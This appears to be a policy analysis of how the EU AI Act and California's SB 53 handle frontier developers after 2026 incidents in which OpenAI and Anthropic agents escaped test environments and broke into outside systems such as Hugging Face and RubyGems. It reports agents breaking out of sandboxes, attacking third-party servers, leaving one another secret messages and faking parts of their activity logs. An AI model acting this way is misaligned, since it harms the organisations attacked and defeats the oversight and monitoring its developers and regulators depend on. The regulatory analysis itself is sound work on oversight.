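The European Union has claimed some of the broadest powers over frontier developers of any government. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents, examine models and prepare fines. By early December 2026, four months after it gained these powers, it had used only the power to demand information. Four months is a short time for a regulator, but lawyers and lawmakers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. This disagreement matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

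### What developers must do

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The main duties, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, are to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A company could do all of this without changing how it trains or tests its models.

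Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. The European Commission counts loss of control and hacking among those risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The provider must also secure the model against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the *EU AI Act*.

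Article 55 does not specify how secure a test environment must be or how many outside testers are enough. Much of that detail is in the code of practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that doesn't sign the code must show another way that it complies with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

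Companies have practical reasons to sign the code. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and that other companies can expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. In return, signatories of the safety chapter have promised to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. These promises are more specific than much of the wording in the companies' own safety frameworks, and the Office can check whether companies keep them.

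### The powers and the fines

The Commission's powers over model providers come in steps, and Christoph describes them as designed to escalate.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can include source code | The information is insufficient, or the Act's panel of independent scientists has issued an alert about systemic risk |
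| 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

Before taking any of the first three steps, the Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Companies often settle EU competition cases in a similar way. If the commitments are specific, such a settlement could change a developer's testing practices much sooner than a fine would.

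The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for four kinds of misconduct: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, disregarding a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. A company that withholds information to hide a breach therefore risks as large a fine as it would for the breach itself. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover, for obstructing requests and evaluations, but the official text does not. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

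In Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, which predates amendments made in July 2026, the power to make a provider comply covers Article 53 and Article 54 (which requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU) but not Article 55. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. If that wording still stands, the Commission could fine a company for a careless risk assessment without evaluating any model, but would need an evaluation before it could order the company to repair its sandbox. That would be a poor fit for a regulator that wants to fix problems before punishing companies for them.

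Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also sees a limit to market bans. He told Joana Soares, a journalist at Tech Policy Press, that a provider can respond by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that regulators specify measures to prevent the next incident, such as cutting models off from the internet until a company has solved its safety problems. OpenAI did roughly this on its own initiative in July.

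### A year of duties without powers

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions special rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission could not fine a provider for breaking either article until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Lawmakers had planned this gap. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes it as a period in which providers had to comply before enforcement began. For instance, they had to notify the Commission once they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office spent the year receiving information and holding private discussions with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. In these, its staff review a provider's methods for assessing and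 reducing risk and press for improvements.

The Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" for judging whether a company complies and for clarifying what the law requires. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. The Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" and that the dialogues would continue and, if anything, intensify.

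The Office has good reasons to start with dialogues. Article 55 refers to the state of the art in evaluation, and most of the people who know it work for the companies. An official will usually learn more by asking an engineer how a test works than by asking a lawyer for all documents relating to tests. The dialogues also let the Office work out what it considers acceptable before it has to defend that view in court. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the approach before August as "very cooperative".

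Outsiders cannot tell what the dialogues achieved. The Commission says it used them to improve companies' practices, but it has not published a list of what any company changed. OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions from May to July 2026, near the end of the dialogue year. It would be useful to know whether the Office had asked about test environments by then, and what answer it received. Even without the answers, a record of the questions would show whether the Office understood the practice it was supervising.

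### The first requests for information

A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler does. This minor difference may have arisen because companies received the requests before the news became public.

The requests went to two groups. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, let independent experts evaluate them and monitor them after release. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Either the summer's incidents influenced the questions or the Office already knew what to ask about.

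The other group was more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. The Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Most of the first requests were therefore probably about missing paperwork. A missing summary is a sensible first target for a small office because it is easy to detect and hard to excuse, but it has very little to do with whether an agent can escape a sandbox.

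Not every leading developer received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend this approach, in which the regulator sends formal requests only to companies that aren't already talking to it. It works well if the Office can tell whether a company is being frank or just pleasant. If it can't, a developer with a large policy team might use friendly talks to delay a formal request, and so delay the point at which a misleading answer becomes punishable.

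The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the Office supervises finished AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Refusing would be riskier for a model provider, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, whether or not the request is a simple one. Mätzler, who represents the companies that had to answer, says the Office had "done its homework".

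### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, a day after Anthropic disclosed its breaches, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Financial Express reported from Reuters. One official told journalists that each company had privately informed the Commission of its incidents before they became public. The same official said the Commission would consider whether to take more formal action, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*, a Romanian report.

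The next steps took until autumn. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) for this account. Euronews published the article on 14 October and reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. In remarks published by ECO, Virkkunen said the further questions of early November covered how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

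The dates in these reports don't quite match. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached the companies in October, while Virkkunen gives 6 November. The simplest explanation is that the Commission approached them twice. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, published by the small French technology site KultureGeek, supports this. It reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and had received the replies on 24 November.

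On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people and reported that formal cases might open in December or January. By then the Commission had not announced a case, found a breach or imposed a fine.

By Virkkunen's account, 14 weeks passed between the officials' remarks on 31 July and the specific questions of 6 November. Even if the first questions about the incidents went out in October, the delay was more than two months. Officials already knew about the incidents because the companies had told them. Meanwhile, the companies decided for themselves which work to pause and when to resume it.

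### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Legal doubt may explain some of that delay. Article 2(8) exempts work done before release. As Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, a narrower category that would not fit most of a commercial developer's work.

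The Commission nevertheless says the duties begin long before release. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it takes place months before a product exists. On this view, a developer that lets a half-finished model onto the internet has failed to meet a duty that already applied.

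The Commission has also published a statement that is very hard to reconcile with this. It writes in *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers for the general public, that research, development and prototyping before a model's release "are not subject to this regulation". A company's lawyers would surely quote that sentence in court. It may be a simplification for readers who want to know whether the law applies to a student project. Even so, a regulator that has told the public an activity is outside the law will have difficulty fining anyone for how they carried it out.

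Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, takes a position between the two. In an AFP report, Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, he repeats the argument that the Act can apply to a test if a loss of control affects the EU market. On this reading, the Commission's authority may depend on whether an incident affected European organisations, which explains why it keeps asking which incidents did. But Article 2(8) contains no such condition. His reading also makes coverage depend on what happens after a test has gone wrong, so a developer building a sandbox would not know whether the Act governed it until something escaped.

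Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members want the exemption closed. They told AFP that the law does not apply to research, development or tests, and that this leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". They also regret that the EU gave up plans to make AI providers liable for damage. Their view of the exemption deserves weight because Benifei helped to write it, although politicians who are asking for a new law also have a reason to stress the gaps in the current rules.

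Benifei also told Soares that the Office can already obtain access to models, run evaluations, require mitigation and recall dangerous models, but he was speaking of models on the EU market. He can consistently believe that the Office has strong powers over these products and almost none over experiments.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that experts have not reached a consensus on how the Act applies to models still in testing, because it is a product law centered on when a product enters the market. Most products can do little harm to the public before they ship, so product law has seldom had to address that risk. He compares the problem with EU liability rules, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. For AI, he asks whether it should be enough to say that nobody wanted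 the escape, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent it.

The strength of a case would depend on the particular model. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU before the test, the exemption for testing before release would not obviously apply. Anthropic's breaches involved three versions of Claude, including Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available to a limited number of partners. For these models, the Commission would have to establish when each test took place and whether such limited access counts as placing a model on the EU market.

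A model can also fall under the Act without being for sale. In its 2024 answers, the European Commission explains that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer whose staff use its newest model to write code may therefore already have to meet the full set of duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* also mentions internal processes that are essential for a product or that affect people's rights.

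The hardest case is OpenAI's unreleased research model. It fits the exemption quite well, unless the company was using it internally for something other than tests. The Commission could argue that the model came from the same pre-training run as a product, and was therefore another version of that product and subject to the same duties. The Office can request OpenAI's training records to check whether this is true. If it isn't, the Commission may have a stronger case about the model that did less harm than about this one.

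Two other ways around the exemption look less promising. The first is that the exemption does not cover real-world tests. An agent attacking live servers is in real-world conditions, but a company that believed the agent was in a closed environment can fairly answer that it was not conducting a real-world test. The second is recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, under which the duty to comply still applies once research results in a marketed system. That might let the Commission examine a model's development after its release, but it would not cover a model that stays in the laboratory.

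The argument from Bloomberg's sources, that the escapes show a failure of risk assessment, looks stronger. A developer with advanced models on the market has a continuing duty under Article 55 to assess risks from development. If models can escape from its test environments, and it builds its next products in the same environments, its assessment of those products is probably inadequate. The Commission would then be enforcing a duty attached to a product, using the test as evidence. The companies might object to penalties for the Hugging Face attack and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, because these took place before the Commission could fine anybody. That objection would be weaker against a penalty for an inadequate risk assessment that was still in use after 2 August.

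### The missing RubyGems report

The dispute over testing already affects what the Office finds out. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service where programmers download software. OpenAI filed no formal report about this with the Commission. Soares writes that the Act required one and that Brussels has admitted none was filed.

Whether the Act required a report is unsettled. If Article 2(8) covers the test, OpenAI may not have owed one. If the Act applies, someone still has to decide whether the event was a serious incident, and on Regnier's reading it would also matter whether the loss of control had any effect in the EU. OpenAI told the Commission about the much larger Hugging Face attack before the public knew. The company may have judged that RubyGems fell below the threshold, or its safety staff may not have told the colleagues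 who deal with the Commission.

Virkkunen has spoken of incident reports as something developers always owe. The Commission could help by publishing what it thinks a developer must report from a test, which would not need a new law or a fine. At present, a company that keeps quiet about a similar event can plausibly say that it read the exemption differently. Once the Commission had published its view, a company that did so would be taking a known risk.

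The RubyGems case also shows how a gap in the law can make officials look badly informed. If the Act was drafted without a clear duty for the company to report the escape, an official might first read about it in a newspaper, and hiring more engineers would not have produced a report.

### What the Office knows and who works there

The AI Office is small for what it has to do. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. In a report that Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

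Many of the 145 do work other than supervision, so Pour Demain's figure of 160 is better compared with the two teams closest to supervision. Those teams have 72 people, less than half of 160, and some of the 72 probably have other duties too. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which would bring the number to 110 if all of them went to these teams. Recent amendments to the Act have also given the Office more to supervise, including AI systems that a company builds on its own models. Pour Demain's estimate is one group's view of future needs, but nobody seems to be arguing that the Office has too many people.

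The Commission's request for more staff is evidence that its leaders don't want a weak regulator. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so new staff will arrive well over a year after the duties began, and hiring takes time. The delay looks more like ordinary budgeting than a decision to hold the Office back, though the effect on developers is much the same either way.

Numbers are a poor measure of understanding, and the Office understands more than the ignorance explanation would suggest. It asked the right questions about outside testers and escape-proof environments. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could tell it what a company's leaders don't know or won't say. Virkkunen's admission that her officials lacked an overall picture is still good evidence of a problem with detection. But ignorance cannot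 explain why the Office asked detailed questions about the Hugging Face attack only in the autumn, unless it had trouble understanding what OpenAI told it in July.

The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations does reflect an outdated technical understanding. Lawmakers agreed on it in 2023, when the amount of computation used in training was the best simple guide to what a model could do. Developers have since improved models considerably by letting them compute for longer before answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Later training can also give a model new abilities with a small fraction of the original computation. The threshold may therefore miss a dangerous model that took relatively little computation to train.

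The drafters foresaw some of this, so the Commission can change the threshold or classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. The threshold had little to do with the summer's incidents, because the Commission already treats OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of the most advanced models. The legal dispute is about when their duties begin. If the ageing threshold causes problems, they will more likely involve a smaller company that EU officials aren't talking to.

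Access to models has been a more serious obstacle than expertise. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June. AFP describes long negotiations before the EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model, whose distribution abroad the US government had severely restricted. Article 92 now allows the Commission to demand access, but a company might be unable to comply without violating an American restriction. An unnamed European official told AFP that the situation could happen again.

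### Pressure from Washington

The Commission has strong reasons to worry about American retaliation. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the conduct of large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened substantial tariffs. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would also penalize a prominent American company, and Trump has made American dominance in AI a national aim.

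This pressure did not obviously lead the Commission to avoid American developers or delay its new powers. It sent its first requests the month after Trump's threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients by the autumn. The Commission could also have postponed enforcement through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed in November 2025. The package delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Christoph noted in May, while negotiations were still under way, that it left the August date for general-purpose models unchanged, and the powers later began on time.

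The Commission has also not used Article 2(8) as an excuse for inaction, although four members of the European Parliament endorsed the narrower reading of its powers. It has publicly insisted that it has the power to act, which makes it harder to do nothing later.

Still, the Commission risks less by claiming a power than by using it. Questioning companies or meeting with them is unlikely to start a trade war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, while her spokesperson rejected the idea that new safeguards were needed because the EU already had "everything in place". The Commission's decision on whether to open a formal case would reveal the effect of American pressure, but by early December nobody outside the Commission could see how it was making that decision. A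 postponement to January might be a response to American pressure, or it might only mean that the Commission's lawyers needed more time.

In a letter before August, researchers and campaign groups told von der Leyen and Virkkunen that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Benifei's request for "political backing" suggests a similar concern. The signatories and Benifei know Brussels well, but their concern is about future decisions and isn't evidence about those already made.

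### Patience, routine and the Commission's defence

The Commission says the law is working as intended. Regnier says several providers have already complied with the Commission's requests, although he did not name them. He also says the rules suit the situation and that Europeans can feel safe because of them. The claim about safety goes too far while lawyers still disagree about whether the rules cover tests at all. But the Office's pace is easier to defend than its critics sometimes admit.

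The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph points out that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. A formal AI case in December or January would follow a similar pace, coming four or five months after the powers began. However, the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

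Acting too quickly could also do lasting damage. The first case against a frontier developer will probably go to court, because the companies can afford to litigate and Article 2(8) gives them a credible argument. If the Commission lost on that point, it would lose its claim to supervise testing at every company. It might be worth taking a few extra weeks to establish which model was on the market when, and which victims were in Europe.

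This defence explains caution about a fine better than it explains the delay in asking questions. The Commission could have asked OpenAI in August how many of its agents had escaped without committing itself to any reading of Article 2(8), and Article 91 let it request whatever information it needed to assess compliance. Perhaps officials first wanted to see what the companies would hand over voluntarily, which is the approach their guidance describes. Or perhaps the general requests were already going through internal approvals and nobody wanted to send a different one. The published dates are consistent with either explanation.

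The Office's actions after the companies supplied documents fit a patient strategy somewhat better. It judged the documents insufficient, escalated to formal requests, and then asked for more. If Bloomberg's sources are right, it was preparing the next step within ten days of receiving the replies. An office acting only from habit might have sent another round of questions, and one nervous about Washington might have said it was satisfied. However, the formal requests and the planned case both followed enormous publicity, so they do not show how the Office treats a company whose failures get no press coverage.

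Risto Uuk, who follows the Act for the Future of Life Institute, calls the requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act. Touzet expects the first three to six months, a period that would end by early February 2027, to set the tone for years. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic before then would show companies that the Office is willing to go beyond dialogue. It would also give the companies' lawyers a strong reason to use Article 2(8) as their first defence.

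## California: a disclosure law meets its first large incident

The European Commission insists that its law may cover the attack on Hugging Face, but California's emergency officials took less than three weeks to say that SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, did not require a report of it. A deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three months later the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack under laws not written for AI.

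### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that pass a threshold of training computation and have at least $500 million in revenue, a figure from MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. When Newsom signed the law, the non-profit newsroom San Francisco Public Press counted only five such companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

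California's law requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company writes the framework itself and can change it, but it must follow the version in force and may not mislead anyone about whether it does. It may redact trade secrets if it gives a reason, and the law gives the state no authority to see the redacted text.

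A developer must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this report goes to the state, not the public. The report needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary.

Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so neither a campaign group nor a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into can sue the developer under SB 53.

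### What California left out

SB 53 was a second attempt. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer must determine whether its model could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure | The developer describes its own approach to catastrophic risk and follows it |
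| Audit | An outside auditor checks safety practices every year | No audit |
| Shutdown | The developer must maintain a kill switch | No such duty |
| Safety plans | The Attorney General can read them in full | The company can redact trade secrets, and the state cannot review the redactions |

The opposition to SB 1047 explains these cuts better than Newsom's veto message does. In the message, he objected that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", but SB 53 also applies mainly to a handful of very large developers. Some 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Wiener told KQED that he then worked hard with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful "and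 that he would sign".

Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto recommended outside audits, and SB 53 required them until the last weeks before it passed. Lawmakers then deleted the requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited reports of stolen or altered model weights to cases in which somebody is hurt. Another amendment strengthened the bill by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. When the newsroom asked who had wanted each change, the senator's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

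So nobody outside those talks can say whether the industry got the audits removed. To call this capture as Wei and colleagues define it, one would have to identify the mechanism, and the secrecy prevents that. Legislators also had their own reasons to regulate lightly, since a state watchdog had estimated that AI could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. The preference for light regulation is clear, though. Wiener himself told a colleague at a hearing, "This bill is very light touch."

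Because of that preference, the state later seemed not to know whether developers were following the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Without audits or a right to read the redacted passages, the state has few ways to find out.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Wiener may be right about coverage, but it is harder to say whether an annual audit would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test in June and still let it continue. Wiener also had an interest in defending the bill, since he wrote it and was running for Congress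 when he made the claim.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute in detail.

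OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 forbids, by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards are needed only if a model with high cybersecurity risk can also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes and its own experts' judgement.

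Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could hardly prove that the new one lacked that ability.

Even if OpenAI was right about its own intentions, the episode shows a weakness in the law. The company wrote the rule, explained what the rule meant when it released the model, chose the tests and judged the results. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General could have challenged this in court, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

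### Why lawyers doubt that OpenAI owed a report

The attack on Hugging Face tested a different part of SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares this definition with what the public knew in July, and notes that New York and Illinois use the same one.

| Kind of incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
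|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Damage far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

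Everything therefore depends on the deception clause, and a developer has to report only if every part of that clause is true.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July this was uncertain, because agents can break through a barrier to solve a task without hiding anything, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether these agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence became stronger in late August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

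The law's exemption for tests is narrower than some news reports suggested. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption as covering only tests designed to bring out the deception itself, whereas OpenAI's test was supposed to measure hacking skill on set tasks. Their reading is closer to the law's wording.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack did limited damage, and Arnold and Llerena observe that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences somewhat. A prosecutor could cite OpenAI's own statements. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no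 human directed". OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a warning about what such agents might do some day does not prove that this incident made a catastrophe more likely.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that the law arguably required no report. The Office of Emergency Services was less cautious in what it told the legislature, and it spoke before METR had published its findings on the faked logs. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident was not routine, since hundreds of agents attacked another company for days.

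The deeper problem is how the law is drafted. To know whether it must report, a developer has to decide whether its models were deceptive and whether the danger of a catastrophe has grown, which are the same questions the state would want a report to address. The legal-reach explanation fits this part well, although lawmakers had chosen the law's reach a year earlier.

OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. In August 2025 it had urged Newsom to align California's rules with national standards and warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential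 information. The agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own servers in early July would not meet that definition, because no third party was involved. But OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

### The Attorney General's case

Californians elect their Attorney General, Rob Bonta, separately from the governor, so he does not depend on the governor for his job. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Around the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

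Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and assured the public all along that it kept the tests under strict control. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these incidents itself, and they may not all have been attacks on others.

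In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive effort to understand what happened and would keep working with Bonta's office. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, even an official with the power to compel answers could not find out what happened in the company's test environments. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

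The complaint's title cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. This is a little surprising, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public, which sounds close to what SB 53 forbids. But under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, or argue over what OpenAI meant by an ambiguous sentence in its framework. He can also ask for much more than a fine, including an order to change how the company tests models and the surrender of any profits from unsafe practices.

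The claim about misleading statements also requires less technical knowledge than one might expect. A court needs expert witnesses to decide how strong a sandbox should be, but it can much more easily compare a promise of constant oversight with several weeks of unnoticed escapes. A lack of technical knowledge may be less of an obstacle where a law punishes false assurances than where it sets a technical standard.

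Bonta sued about two months after announcing an investigation, faster than one would expect of an office ruled by routine. He sued even though AI money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, with about half of the industry's venture capital in California connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison with Brussels is not quite fair, because a prosecutor can begin with allegations, while the Commission must reach its own findings before it fines anyone. Bonta also acted after one of the most widely publicised failures in the industry's history, so we can infer little from his speed about how he would handle a less publicised violation, such as the one alleged in February.

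Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX companies, so it avoids OpenAI's objection about being singled out. SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to sue, but the Unfair Competition Law gives these groups another way into court, though they are asking for court orders and not for SB 53's fines.

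### What a fine costs a frontier developer

The simplest way to estimate whether a penalty deters is to multiply its size by the chance of paying it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute, and believes it has a 10% chance of being fined the maximum for a breach.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it | Expected penalty at a 10% chance |
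|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes | $100,000 |
| SB 53, original draft | $10 million | 2 hours 11 minutes | $1 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days | $120 million |

Suppose that proper monitoring of its test environments would cost this developer $50 million a year. Under SB 53, a company concerned only with fines would not pay for the monitoring even if it were certain to be fined once a year. Under the AI Act, it would pay if the yearly chance of the maximum fine exceeded about 4%. Safeguards do cost money in practice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said tighter security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work".

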